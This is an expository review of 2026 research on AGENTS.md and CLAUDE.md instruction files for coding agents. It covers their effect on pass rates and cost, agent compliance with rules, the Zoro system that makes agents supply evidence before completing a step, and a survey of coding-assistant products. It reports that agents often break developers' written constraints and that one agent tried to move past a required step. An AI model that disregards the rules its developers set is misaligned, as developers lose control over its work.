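A preference such as "make the smallest change that works" applies to every task, so developers often record it in a file, usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the agent loads at the start of each session. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that 98% of projects with such instructions include at least one rule. About half of the statements are rules, and another 30% describe the project.

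These files have little measurable effect on whether the code passes its tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Agent-generated files lowered the success rate slightly and increased costs by 20 to 23%. Project overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

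The agents acted on the instructions. They used the tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost.

The files had little chance to help in this experiment because the researchers had rewritten each task description to include everything needed for a correct solution, and the tests checked what the code did rather than whether it followed the project's conventions. The shop's rule about zero ratings would matter most when the request leaves it out. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for requirements that the project doesn't already document.

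*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri's review of near misses is more informative. The agents failed because they made programming errors or chose the wrong design, which no fact in the file would have fixed.

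In one project, the file warned that running all the tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran them all 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. The comparison covers only five tasks, but it shows a benefit that a pass rate can't measure.

Agents follow some rules much more reliably than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions against commits that agents made in public projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either every time or never. The low average fits the session logs, in which broken constraints were the most common form of breakdown. Even perfect compliance doesn't prove that a rule had any effect, since the agent might have done the same without it.

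### Making written rules active

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZORO*, tried to make rules harder to ignore. Their system, Zoro, works alongside an existing coding agent:

1. The agent writes a plan, and a language model attaches the relevant rules to each step.
2. The developer decides how strictly to apply each rule. A rule can be a reminder, require evidence, or require evidence and a test.
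3. The agent must submit the evidence before it can mark a step as complete. If any is missing, Zoro returns an error that lists the rules still to prove.
4. The developer reviews the evidence and adds notes where a rule produced the wrong result. A model then proposes new wording, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.

In one example, a rule requires the agent to update existing records whenever it changes the database. The agent adds a new field and tries to continue, but Zoro blocks it until it has updated those records and tested the result.

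The researchers compared four versions of the process on nine tasks, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent followed 51% of the rules when they were only in `AGENTS.md`, 68% when the plan also included them, and 80% when it had to supply evidence as well. The share of requested features that worked rose from 64% to 77%, but this increase could be due to chance.

Zoro helped most with rules about how the agent should work, such as asking before it installs a package. Compliance with these rules rose from 35% to 87%, compared with 59% to 75% for rules about the code itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent can pick up many coding rules from existing files, but that those files don't show when it should ask permission.

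The evaluation used one run per task and version, on projects and rules the researchers had written. The people who scored the sessions also read the chat histories, where Zoro's commands could have revealed which version they were judging. The full process used about four times as many tokens.

Twelve experienced programmers then tried Zoro on two tasks each. All said they would use a system like it, but five reported more mental effort because of the amount of text and having to switch between windows. One participant's rule against showing personal information led the agent to leave out a customer ID that the program needed, so the participant corrected the rule by listing which fields counted as personal. Of 13 rules that participants rewrote after the first task and reused, 12 worked in the second.

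The agent's evidence, like a generated specification, can contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Ma and colleagues warn that developers may trust the evidence too much. They suggest using ordinary software to check rules that don't require a language model.

### Which ideas reached products, and for whom

*The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025) compared 58 products with 32 academic prototypes. By mid-2025, Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot all offered next-edit suggestions, and Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code supported written project rules. Some products asked clarifying questions. Cursor could also divide a request into steps and wait for approval at each one. This resembles CoLadder's breakdown, but Cursor had no tree of prompts linked to code.

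Grounded abstraction matching and structured prompt editors such as CoLadder remained prototypes. Lau and Guo found that companies mostly advertised speed, while researchers were freer to build tools that slow people down and make them think. This may explain why next-edit suggestions spread and prompt trees didn't, since the suggestions save keystrokes while the trees add work before any code appears. The comparison doesn't show whether the companies took their ideas from research.

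The two authors also describe six types of user. Professional engineers work in large existing projects, so they need tools that use a lot of context and follow project rules. Students need explanations and some encouragement to think about the code. Data scientists need to understand each line to trust an analysis. Managers and marketers who want a quick demonstration may never read the code. These profiles are the authors' own interpretation, which they didn't test with users.

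The experiments add little about how needs differ with programming experience. CoLadder and Zoro were tested only on experienced programmers. Liu and colleagues compared people with more and less experience and found no significant differences in how they rated the spreadsheet tools, but with 24 participants divided between two designs, the study could have detected only a large difference. In interviews, non-programmers in particular said the translated steps helped them trust the results, and they were also the least able to check the hidden code themselves.
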